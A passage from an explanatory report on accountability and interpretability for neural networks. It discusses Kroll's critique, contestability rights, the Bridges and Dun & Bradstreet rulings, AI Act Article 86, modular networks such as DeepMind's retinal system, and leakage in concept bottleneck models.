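*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states that when an AI system causes harm, people must be able to trace its reasoning to find the fault and assign responsibility. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models that match patients with clinical trials. It concludes that these models often lack accountability even when they judge eligibility correctly, because their explanations are inconsistent, leave out relevant conditions or misrepresent the reasoning. By this report's definitions, that is a failure of explainability rather than accountability, because a model could explain its reasoning perfectly without anyone being accountable for it.

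The argument behind this view can be set out as follows:

1. To hold someone to account for a decision, a forum must judge whether the decision was justified.
2. Whether it was justified depends on the reasons for it.
3. If a network made the decision, or a person simply followed its output, those reasons lie in what the network computed.
4. So the forum needs an explanation of what the network computed in that case.

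*Towards Responsible AI* compares this with how courts consider a person's intent and circumstances when assessing guilt. Intent matters in court because it can distinguish a murder from an accident. But a CNN has no intentions, so the comparison is a better reason to ask about the people who built and used it.

### Kroll's objection

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) in effect rejects the third premise, calling it a category error to look for the justification inside the machine. People chose the network for a purpose and decided it was good enough, and a forum should examine their grounds for that choice.

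Kroll describes two ways to do so. One is to study the design: who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. The other is to study behaviour through tests and audits. For example, the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a risk score used in US bail decisions, without an explanation of any single score. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

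A regulator could treat the hospital's supplier in the same way. If the company had tested its network on 500 patients with heart failure and no pneumonia, and the network had reported pneumonia in 150 of them, the company would struggle to justify selling it for diagnosis. If the company had never run such a test, it would have to explain why not. The regulator would not need to know what produced the 0.82 in either case. Similarly, the board that investigated the Tempe crash could fault Uber's supervision of its operators without explaining why the car's software kept changing the pedestrian's label.

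Kroll compares this standard to the one used in medical malpractice. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome, but they can still be at fault for falling below a proper standard of care. But Kroll admits that hardly anyone has worked out the equivalent standard for software.

Kroll also opposes an individual right to explanation as the remedy for opacity. Explanations of single decisions can miss unfairness that shows up only across a group. A January 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint similarly argues that regulators should set limits an AI system must never cross and monitor whether it stays within them. This approach suits the column's example of a trading agent with a fixed risk limit better than it suits diagnosis, where a wrong answer may not cross any limit.

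Nobody has yet explained everything a large CNN computes, so Kroll overstates the case by claiming that the mechanisms of any system can always be examined and explained. The argument holds without this claim, because a forum can judge the decision to sell a network even if its workings remain obscure. As Kroll acknowledges, a more practical difficulty is that the people who need design records for a review generally cannot get them. Even good audit data has no effect unless the authorities act on it.

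### What a person needs to contest a decision

The main reply to Kroll is that a forum must also hear individual complaints. A 30 percent error rate among patients with heart failure is a good reason to question the company, but a patient cannot tell from it whether their own result was wrong. To contest a decision, people have to say what was wrong with it, which is hard if they do not know the reasons for it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the related point that the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may be very different from what one affected person needs.

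This reply is convincing, but it does not show that the person needs an explanation of the network's computation. The same paper notes that knowing how uncertain a model was can help someone challenge a decision, although this information is not really an explanation. If a human makes the final decision, the person challenging it also needs to know how that human used the model's recommendation. For the hospital's patient, the important fact may be that the doctor was undecided and followed the model's recommendation.

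Some explanations are also a poor basis for a complaint. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from recourse, which means changing one's own situation to get a better result, such as by paying off a loan. It finds that counterfactual explanations, LIME and the related method Anchors are of limited value for contesting decisions. For example, applicants given the counterfactual "You would have got the loan if you had earned 5,000 euros more" learn what to change, but not whether the lender was right to refuse them.

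*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists other ways a challenge can fail. People may receive an explanation they cannot check, have evidence but nowhere to take it, or reach an appeals body with no clear standards. Among the cases its researchers could observe, access to evidence was strongly associated with success. This does not prove that the evidence caused the success, since people with strong cases or good lawyers may also get evidence more easily.

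In *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm argue that patients have a right to contest AI decisions and that this right should determine how much hospitals must disclose. Their earlier paper, *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), says that patients need information about how the system uses data, its possible biases, its performance, and how work is divided between it and the staff. A hospital could supply most of this without explaining how the network reached a particular score.

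How much a person needs to know the network's reasons depends on whether they can check its answer another way. Another radiologist can look at the same X-ray, and further tests showed that the patient had heart failure, so the patient can prove the diagnosis wrong without knowing anything about the network. Someone refused credit cannot prove that they would have repaid the loan, because they never received it. They may have to challenge the reasons for the refusal instead, and to do that they need to know what the reasons were. The second premise is therefore much stronger for credit than for diagnosis.

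Philosophers also disagree about whether people are owed such reasons. One argument in favour is that people need them to defend their interests and adapt to the rules that govern them. *No right to an explanation* argues that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. Courts have settled narrower questions, and two judgments show when courts do and do not ask for an explanation.

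### The police force that did not check for bias

South Wales Police tested live face recognition in public places, using software called NeoFace Watch to compare people's faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged this use in court. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that the force had, among other faults, breached its equality duty. This duty requires public authorities to consider, before they adopt a policy, how it might affect people of different races and sexes.

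A lower court had thought it important that nobody had shown the software was biased. The Court of Appeal held that this reasoning was backwards, because the duty exists to make authorities look for such problems. The force also pointed out that two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree on a match before anyone was stopped. The judges replied that people misidentify faces too, and that this check did not show whether the software was biased.

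The force's other evidence came from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, 82 correct and 208 false, and seen no sign of bias. "White north European" people made up 98 percent of the correct alerts and 98.5 percent of the false ones. The court found this insufficient because the officer did not know the race or sex of everyone who had passed the cameras. The force deleted almost all of its data on those people immediately, to protect privacy.

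The percentages imply about 205 false alerts for white people and 3 for everyone else. These counts are compatible with bias in either direction, because the number of people scanned in each group is missing. In an invented example where the cameras scanned 100,000 white people, the false alert rate for white people would be about 0.2 percent. If the cameras also scanned 500 other people, the rate for that group would be 0.6 percent, about three times as high. If they scanned 5,000 other people, it would be 0.06 percent, less than a third as high.

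The supplier could have helped, but would not release the details of its training data. A witness from the supplier's group of companies said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact makeup was commercially sensitive. An expert for Bridges replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The court did not decide who was right. It accepted that the secrecy might be understandable, but held that the force still had to carry out its duty and could not delegate it. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

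The judgment supports Kroll's view, because the court held the police to account for their decision to use the software and did not ask anyone to explain a single match. But such a ruling has limits. The equality duty applies to public authorities and concerns how they reach a decision, so the judges never found out whether the software was biased. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, and both sides agreed that this remedy was enough.

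### The customer refused a phone contract

The other case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a customer known in court as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed CK as not creditworthy. It told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and disclosed a score that suggested very good credit. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

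In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a genuine right to an explanation. Its main reason was that these people also have a right to state their view and contest the decision, which they cannot exercise effectively without understanding why the decision was made.

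The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their personal data the company used and how. It must also be concise and easy to understand, which rules out a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step. The company must provide this explanation even if the system is complex. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

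This distinguishes explainability from interpretability much as the table does. An expert might understand the agency's formula perfectly, but CK might learn nothing from being sent it. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, so an account of equal weighting would not be enough if the agency used some other procedure.

The suggestion about different data is harder to apply to a CNN. If CK were told that a different address would have changed the result, this might reveal an error in the records or an unfair criterion. For a CNN reading an X-ray, the change would have to make medical sense, such as a larger or smaller heart, because the patient would learn nothing from a change in pixels alone.

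The court also held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The judgment is good evidence that EU law treats reasons as necessary for contesting some decisions. It does not show that every form of accountability requires reasons, because the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The hospital's patient might not qualify, since a doctor prescribed the antibiotics.

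### Who owes the explanation and who holds the evidence

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions in which a person takes part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

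Even this may not help the hospital's patient, because the X-ray system would normally fall under Annex I, which Article 86 does not mention. The company's stated purpose could matter, because Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage. Article 86 might therefore cover a network sold to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, but not one sold to diagnose pneumonia.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, the right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules may not affect it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay concerns sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a plain reading, people can therefore already demand explanations, although the duties to keep logs and to give users of a system the information they need to interpret its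 output do not apply yet. A company might reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, because the rules for classifying systems are also delayed.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, asks for official guidelines on Article 86. It wants organisations to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and to include enough information for people to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain to a regulator. These are a campaign group's proposals, and Article 86 does not specify how detailed an explanation must be.

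The duty to explain a decision falls on the organisation that uses the system, even though it may know little about the system. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that this organisation often lacks the evidence to explain the decision. Its logs may omit the model version, settings or thresholds that shaped the result. At the imagined hospital, the doctor could describe how the score influenced the treatment, but only the company could say what it had tested and changed.

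Courts have dealt with this gap in two ways. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies strongly on it. This placed the duty to explain on the agency, which had the evidence. Without this ruling, people could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender generally would not have the information to give one. In *Bridges*, by contrast, the duty stayed with the police, who had to obtain enough evidence about the supplier's software to meet it.

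Article 86 follows the second approach, at least in who bears the duty. A hospital using a covered system would therefore need a contract requiring the company to preserve the records, disclose its test results and help answer patients' questions. The best time to ask for these terms is before buying the system, because the company still wants the sale.

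## Networks divided into modules

So far the hospital's network has been a single block that takes in pixels and puts out two scores. A designer can instead build a system from modules, each with a stated job and defined interfaces to the others. For example, one network could outline the lungs, the heart and any cloudy areas on an X-ray, and another could make the diagnosis from those outlines alone. A doctor could then check whether the outlines were right, even if nobody understood the inside of either network.

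A network has modular transparency if people know what each part is for and can read what passes between the parts, even if the parts themselves are opaque. *NeurCAM* (2024) cites a similar definition by Murdoch and colleagues, who call a model modular if a user can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction process independently of the rest. Modular transparency is less demanding than decomposability, because the calculations inside each part need not make sense. But dividing a network into layers is not enough to make it transparent in this way. VGG's layers have clear boundaries, but they pass on up to 512 channels of numbers that no doctor could check.

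### An eye-scan system in two stages

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind, which the AI company DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only.

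A mapping network first assigns each point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. It learned from 877 scans in which people had labelled about 3 of the 128 slices by hand. A referral network then makes the recommendation from this tissue map alone. It learned from the maps and correct referrals for 14,884 scans. The full system runs five copies of each network. Where the five maps differ, a doctor can see that the scan is ambiguous.

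De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients, using later medical records to establish the correct referrals. The system was wrong in 5.5 percent of cases. Eight experts judged the same scans. The best two were wrong in 6.7 and 6.8 percent of cases, which is not significantly different from the system's error rate, and the other six did significantly worse than the system. Five of the eight came close to the system's performance when they also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed urgent care.

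The researchers also trained a single network to predict the referral directly from the scan, and its error rate was 5.5 percent too. Using the readable map therefore did not reduce accuracy here, though it required people to label thousands of slices.

### A new scanner

The division proved its worth when De Fauw and colleagues tried scans from another manufacturer's machine.

| Test | Wrong referrals |
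|---|---|
| Original scanner | 5.5 percent of 997 patients |
| New scanner, system unchanged | 46.6 percent of 116 patients |
| New scanner, mapping network retrained | 3.4 percent of 116 patients |

They retrained the mapping network with 152 additional hand-labelled scans from the new machine and left the referral network unchanged, so they needed no new referral labels. The final error rate of 3.4 percent represents only four patients, so it does not show that the system did better on the new scanner than on the old one. In a smaller trial with a third make of scanner, six labelled scans only partly fixed the problem, cutting the error rate from 16.4 to 9.8 percent.

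The experiment also showed that the fault lay in the mapping network, which had marked unfamiliar patterns as extra layers of the retina. These errors were visible in the maps, and once the maps improved, the same referral network did well. If a single network had failed on 46.6 percent of patients, an engineer would have known that something was wrong but not where.

### Finding the stage that made a mistake

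The same reasoning applies to a single patient. Suppose the system recommends observation for someone who needs urgent care. A specialist draws the correct tissue map, and an engineer feeds it to the referral network in place of the automatic map.

- If the recommendation changes to urgent, the error came from the automatic map.
- If it stays at observation, the referral network is at fault, or the map has no way to show what matters in this case.

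The test is laborious because a complete map covers 128 slices, so the specialist would probably correct the automatic map where it looked wrong. Another difficulty is that the referral network learned from automatic maps, and small differences in a hand-drawn map, such as smoother borders, might affect its output. The engineer could check for this by substituting hand-drawn maps for patients whom the system had referred correctly. The recommendations for these patients should not change.

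The interface also limits what the system can diagnose. De Fauw and colleagues note that their map gives each point only one label and may lack information that other diagnoses need. If the X-ray system's outlines had a single label for "cloudy lung", its diagnostic network could not use the texture of the clouding to tell infection from fluid.

This loss of information can help by blocking shortcuts. A map with no label for the mark of a portable X-ray machine would hide that mark from the diagnostic network. The protection is imperfect, because hearts tend to look larger on X-rays taken in bed, and the map's outlines would preserve that clue.

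De Fauw and colleagues trained the mapping network only to reproduce maps that people had drawn. This safeguard, which other modular systems lack, meant that training did not reward the network for passing on other information that might help with the referral.

### Modules assembled for each question

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that answers questions about images. For each question, the system selects small modules from a stock and connects them according to the question's grammar. Most of the modules pass each other attention maps, which are grids of numbers that mark places in the image.

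Take the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?" and a picture with only three positions, where a red square is at the top and a blue circle at the bottom. If every module worked perfectly, the maps would be:

| Module | Intended job | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attend[red] | Mark red things | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| attend[circle] | Mark circles | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| re-attend[above] | Mark what is above the circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
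| combine[and] | Keep places marked both "red" and "above" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A final module, measure[is], checks whether any place is still marked and outputs "yes". For a question such as "What color is the truck?", the last module would instead output the colour of the marked part of the image.

The system correctly answered 90.6 percent of 244 yes-or-no questions about simple coloured shapes. A conventional network scored 65.3 percent, barely better than the 63.0 percent from always giving the more common answer. The modules also worked in new combinations. When trained without the longest questions, the system still answered 89.7 percent of them correctly.

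The advantage was much smaller on ordinary photographs, where the system scored 55.1 percent and the best earlier system scored 54.1. Even this result depended on a separate language network that read the question and predicted a likely answer, such as "brown" for the colour of a bear. In a preliminary test, the full system scored 54.8 percent, but the modules alone scored 42.7. Someone who looked only at the modules' maps could therefore be wrong about where an answer came from.

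A deeper problem is that a module's name doesn't guarantee what it does. Andreas and colleagues call the names "a notational convenience", because training rewards only the final answer and nothing forces attend[dog] to look for dogs. They expected each module to learn its intended function because many questions use the same module, and the maps they inspected for the coloured shapes looked right.

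### Modules that do not do their named jobs

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked this assumption systematically in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. Their networks judged whether a sentence about two photographs was true. For "All the dogs are black", the modules were supposed to find the dogs, pick out the black ones, count both groups and compare the totals. In one example the network correctly answered "false", but the module for finding dogs had missed one. It was also performing the function of the module for picking out black things.

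For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. The researchers scored the modules by F1, which combines the share of selected boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes that the module selected. A module that selects two of three dogs and nothing else has shares of 1 and 2/3, for an F1 of 0.8. The highest possible average F1 was 0.89, because the modules had to choose from boxes that another program proposed, and these boxes did not always fit the objects.

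| Network | Accuracy (percent) | F1 of modules |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7 | – |
| Modules, with a flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counter that also allows for overlapping and doubtful boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, after training two modules on labelled objects | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module also limited to its own words | 68.7 | 0.47 |

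The most accurate modular network had the least faithful modules. Its counting module had access to the image, so it could learn to count dogs by itself, regardless of the other modules' output. A counter that only adds up probabilities cannot do this. If the finding module gives three dogs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the total is 1.8 instead of 3, and training can correct it only by improving the finding module. But such a counter is crude, since it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5 percent each as one object, even if all the boxes are empty.

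Giving modules access to the whole sentence could also cause errors. In one example, a module that should have found llamas selected none of those in the picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas were not eating. Limiting each module to its own words fixed this error.

The remedies lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and required many labelled objects, and the modules still reached only about half the possible score. They did much better on common objects than on rare ones, averaging 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for safety pins. In a related test on written passages, however, extra labels for the modules' outputs made them more faithful and raised the system's score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

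These networks relied on a transformer, but the problem could affect any system whose training rewards only the final answer. If the hospital's supplier trained an outlining network and a diagnostic network together on diagnoses alone, the outlining network might learn to label anything that helps predict pneumonia as "cloudy lung". Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) similarly warn in their brain imaging survey, *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, that building explanations into a deep network does not make it as transparent as a short decision tree, and that people still have to validate the explanations.

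### Training a single network to form clusters

Designers do not always know in advance which modules a task needs, so they may want training to form them. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that ordinary training tends not to do this, even when the task divides naturally into parts. In its experiments, separate modules emerged when researchers added noise that grew with a neuron's output, but not when the noise had a fixed size.

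A more direct method is to penalise connections between distant parts of the network. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position in space and added the cost of its connections to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ d · |w|,

where w is a weight, d is the distance it spans, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (A similar term penalises biases.) A weight of 0.5 costs 1 over a distance of 2, but only 0.1 over a distance of 0.2. Neurons that work together therefore tend to end up close together. From time to time, the method also swaps two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, if that shortens the connections. As with reordering filters in VGG, the swap does not change what the network computes.

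Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute two formulas that shared no inputs, and it split visibly into two parts. Another network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three clusters, but removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. The clusters seemed to work by something like a vote, so studying one alone could not have explained the network. On handwritten digits, the training method lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 98.0 percent. These were small problems, and the digit network was not convolutional.

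Other penalties encourage clusterability, the degree to which strong connections stay within groups of neurons, regardless of distance. A simple measure of clusterability is the share of total squared weight that lies within groups. If a small network has two weights of 2 within its groups and two weights of 1 between them, the share is 8/10. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that training for clusterability reduced accuracy only slightly in fully connected networks. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to CNNs and reported smaller, more separate circuits.

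A separate cluster may not have an identifiable function. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tested this with a small CNN and 100 ImageNet classes. They divided a fully connected layer near the end into four groups and measured the mutual information between an image's class and the group that responded most strongly. This value is 0 if the two are independent and can reach about 1.39 with four groups.

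| Training | Accuracy (percent) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8 | 0.036 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7 | 0.049 |
| Competition between groups | 57.8 | 0.649 |

The clusterability penalty barely helped. Rossigneux and Haroun's own method makes the groups compete: for each image, the group with the strongest output stays on and the others go to zero. Let q(x) be the four groups' shares of the probability for image x, computed by a softmax over the strength of their outputs. The method adds this term to the loss:

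average of H(q(x)) − H(average of q(x)),

where H is entropy, which is zero when one group has all the probability and highest when all four have equal shares. The first half rewards a clear winner for each image. The second rewards equal use of the groups across many images, since otherwise one group might win every time. The term uses no class labels, yet groups emerged for broad categories such as dogs or vehicles.

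The evidence that the groups do different work is weaker than the mutual information suggests. Rossigneux and Haroun removed each group in turn and compared the loss of accuracy on its own classes with the loss on all others. In one layer, accuracy fell by 11.0 points more on the group's own classes, but the difference was almost as large in an ordinary network, at 10.6 points. The method had a clearer advantage in the next layer, where the difference was 18.2 points, against 6.8 in the ordinary network. They also modularised at most three layers, so most of the network remained undivided.

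All these methods treat a module as a group of neurons, but two functions can be separate even if they share every neuron. Suppose one neuron computes s + c and another s − c, where s depends on an image's style and c on its content. Neither neuron is specialised, but half their sum is s and half their difference is c. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations. In one type of recurrent network, which processes its input in steps, removing the right combinations damaged one task selectively, while removing groups of neurons never did. In vision models they found separate combinations for style and content, though there they mainly tested which images each combination represented as similar. An engineer who looks only for clusters of neurons could therefore miss real divisions in a network.

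### Splitting a trained CNN by class

A company that already has a trained network may not want to train a new one. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), Pan and Rajan split a trained CNN into one module per class. They use data to find the part of the network responsible for a class, then turn that part into a small binary classifier for that class. A network that classifies ten animals becomes ten modules, such as "cat or not" and "dog or not", which together can replace the original.

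Pan and Rajan report that splitting a network into modules slightly lowers accuracy, and that reusing or replacing modules within the same data set can improve on the original network. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), however, found that when methods use masks to select each class's weights, recombining the modules lowers accuracy by more than 40 percent. It instead prepares the network for splitting by training it to activate similar neurons for images of the same class and different neurons for images of different classes.

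Rajan's research group argues in *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026) that engineers can trace faulty behaviour to a module and replace it, which could save a lot of retraining. If a company's network recognised fourteen lung and heart conditions but did badly on one, the company might replace only the module for that condition. The group also aims to write contracts that state what each module should output for given inputs, a goal given on its *Modular Deep Learning* page. These contracts would help to assign blame for errors.

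Splitting a network by class helps people understand it much less. A "pneumonia or not" module performs the same task as the hospital's whole network, and it still turns pixels into an answer with no readable step in between. If the original network relied on the mark of a portable X-ray machine, the module cut out of it may too.

### What modules add to the four demands

Dividing a network into modules helps most with interpretability, provided someone has checked that each module does its stated job. An engineer who can inspect the outlines knows roughly how the X-ray system reaches a diagnosis, although the inside of each network remains as opaque as before. The engineer can also predict some of the system's failures, for example on images where the edge of the heart is hard to see.

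Dividing a network into modules can also help with explainability. If the map shows a normal heart when the patient's was enlarged, the patient has a plausible reason for the wrong diagnosis. An engineer can test that reason by correcting the outline and running the diagnostic network again. Unlike a counterfactual made of tiny pixel changes, a corrected outline is visible and makes medical sense. But if the map was right and the diagnostic network still produced the wrong diagnosis, the map can't explain the error, because the diagnostic network is itself a black box.

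Modules help with traceability because records can be kept for each part of the system. The company could set a requirement for how accurately the system outlines the heart and test that separately, which is impossible if no part of the network performs that task. Someone still has to write the requirement and keep the test results. The log also has to identify the version of every module, because an updated outlining network may not suit a diagnostic network trained on the old outlines.

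Modularity does not create accountability, because making the map readable does not oblige anyone to answer questions about it. If the hospital bought the two networks from different companies, a regulator could more easily tell which one had failed. But each company could show that its network had passed its tests and blame the other, unless a contract or law made someone accountable for the combined system.

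## Networks built on named concepts or on examples

A concept bottleneck model has two modules. The first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "enlarged heart", and the second computes the answer from those predictions alone. A prototype network classifies an image by comparing its parts with stored parts of training images. Both designs are meant to supply a reason for each answer without a separate explanation method, but the reason shown can differ from what the network actually used.

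### Predicting the findings first

A concept bottleneck model computes concepts c = g(x) from the image x, and then an answer y = f(c). Usually g is a CNN and f is something small, such as a single weighted sum. For the imagined hospital, suppose there are two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1:

pneumonia = σ(3 · clouding − 4 · enlarged heart − 0.8),

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For the patient's X-ray, g gives 0.9 for clouding and 0.1 for an enlarged heart. The sum is 2.7 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 1.5, and the output is 0.82. A doctor who sees that the heart is in fact enlarged can change the 0.1 to 1. The sum falls to −2.1 and the output to 0.11. The patient also gets a usable reason for the error, which is that the system missed the enlarged heart.

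Researchers had built such models by 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea and gave a simple recipe. They take an ordinary CNN, resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and add a loss for wrong concepts. They count the eye-scan system of De Fauw and colleagues as an earlier example. There are three ways to train the two steps:

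- Independent: g learns the concepts from images, and f learns the answer from the true concepts that people recorded.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- Joint: both learn together, with the loss L(answer) + λ · L(concepts). The smaller λ is, the closer the model comes to an ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify a bird's species from 200 options, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The bird data set, known as CUB, has 11,788 photographs and became the standard test for these models.

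| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Wrong bird species (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task. On the knee task, the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

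To simulate a radiologist's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts per knee cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten were correct, because its f had been trained on true concepts. But a joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when given the true concepts, evidently because its scores did not measure the concepts they were named after.

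Bottlenecks also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified between 48 and 50 percent. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears on many backgrounds and no single background predicts it.

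To train a network on named concepts, somebody has to label every training image with those concepts. For chest X-rays, the labels can come from radiologists' reports. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) used X-rays labelled with 13 yes-or-no findings from such reports, and the task was to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Anyone can recognise some findings, such as a support device attached to the patient, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and others take a radiologist. The concepts that staff can correct therefore depend on who is on duty.

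### How the answer leaks through a concept score

Consider a group of patients who all have clouded lungs, half of them from pneumonia and half from heart failure. The true concept is "present" for everyone, so it cannot help to tell the two illnesses apart. But g produces a number, and joint training might teach it to give 0.9 to the pneumonia patients and 0.6 to the others. If anything above 0.5 counts as "present", every concept prediction is correct. Yet f can separate the two groups perfectly well:

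σ(10 · (0.9 − 0.75)) = 0.82, and σ(10 · (0.6 − 0.75)) = 0.18.

This is leakage, which means that the concept scores carry information about the answer that the concepts' names do not account for. A doctor who reads "clouding: present" for both patients cannot tell why their results differ. Leakage also makes corrections go wrong. If the doctor looks at a heart failure patient's X-ray, agrees that the lungs are clouded and raises the clouding score from 0.6 to 1, the pneumonia score jumps from 0.18 to 0.92.

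Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure of leakage that compares the predicted concept ĉ with the true concept c:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. In the example, the true concept carries no information about the illness and the score carries one bit, which is all there is to know, so leakage is 1. Moreau and colleagues add a version of this measure to the training loss as a penalty. In their models, which classify news articles with pictures, poorly predicted concepts leaked more than well-predicted ones. But good concept accuracy is no guarantee, since the scores in the example are always on the right side of 0.5 and leak everything.

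A blunt remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 then both become 1, so f cannot use the difference between them.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the basic design. Training requires each score to encode its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss.

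To fix this, they add a penalty that pulls each raw score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two patients with clouded lungs would then get nearly the same score, whatever the cause. To test the penalty, they left some relevant properties off the concept list and measured what share of the uncertainty about those properties the model's scores removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal. In one data set, MPI3D, the task was to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts gave little information about the shape.

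| Model | Leakage, shapes | Accuracy, shapes | Leakage, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embedding | 43.2 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Bottleneck with weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Bottleneck with strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

(All figures are percentages. A concept embedding model gives each concept a list of numbers instead of one score.)

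The ordinary bottleneck named 99.9 percent of the shapes correctly, although its concepts seem to support only about 25 percent, so it can hardly have based its answers on those concepts. Almudévar and colleagues therefore do not consider their own model's lower accuracy a defect. On birds, the penalty lowered accuracy by about four points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, even the strong penalty only cut leakage from 18.5 to 17.6 percent, so the method does not always work.

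The shape task was artificial, but an audit of the bird benchmark supports the same conclusion. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, gave classifiers only the concepts that a person had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier named the right species 37.5 percent of the time, whereas published concept models often exceed 70 percent. The gap is large, although 37.5 percent is not an upper limit, because the records are noisy, with a single online worker labelling each photograph, and a CNN may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label loses.

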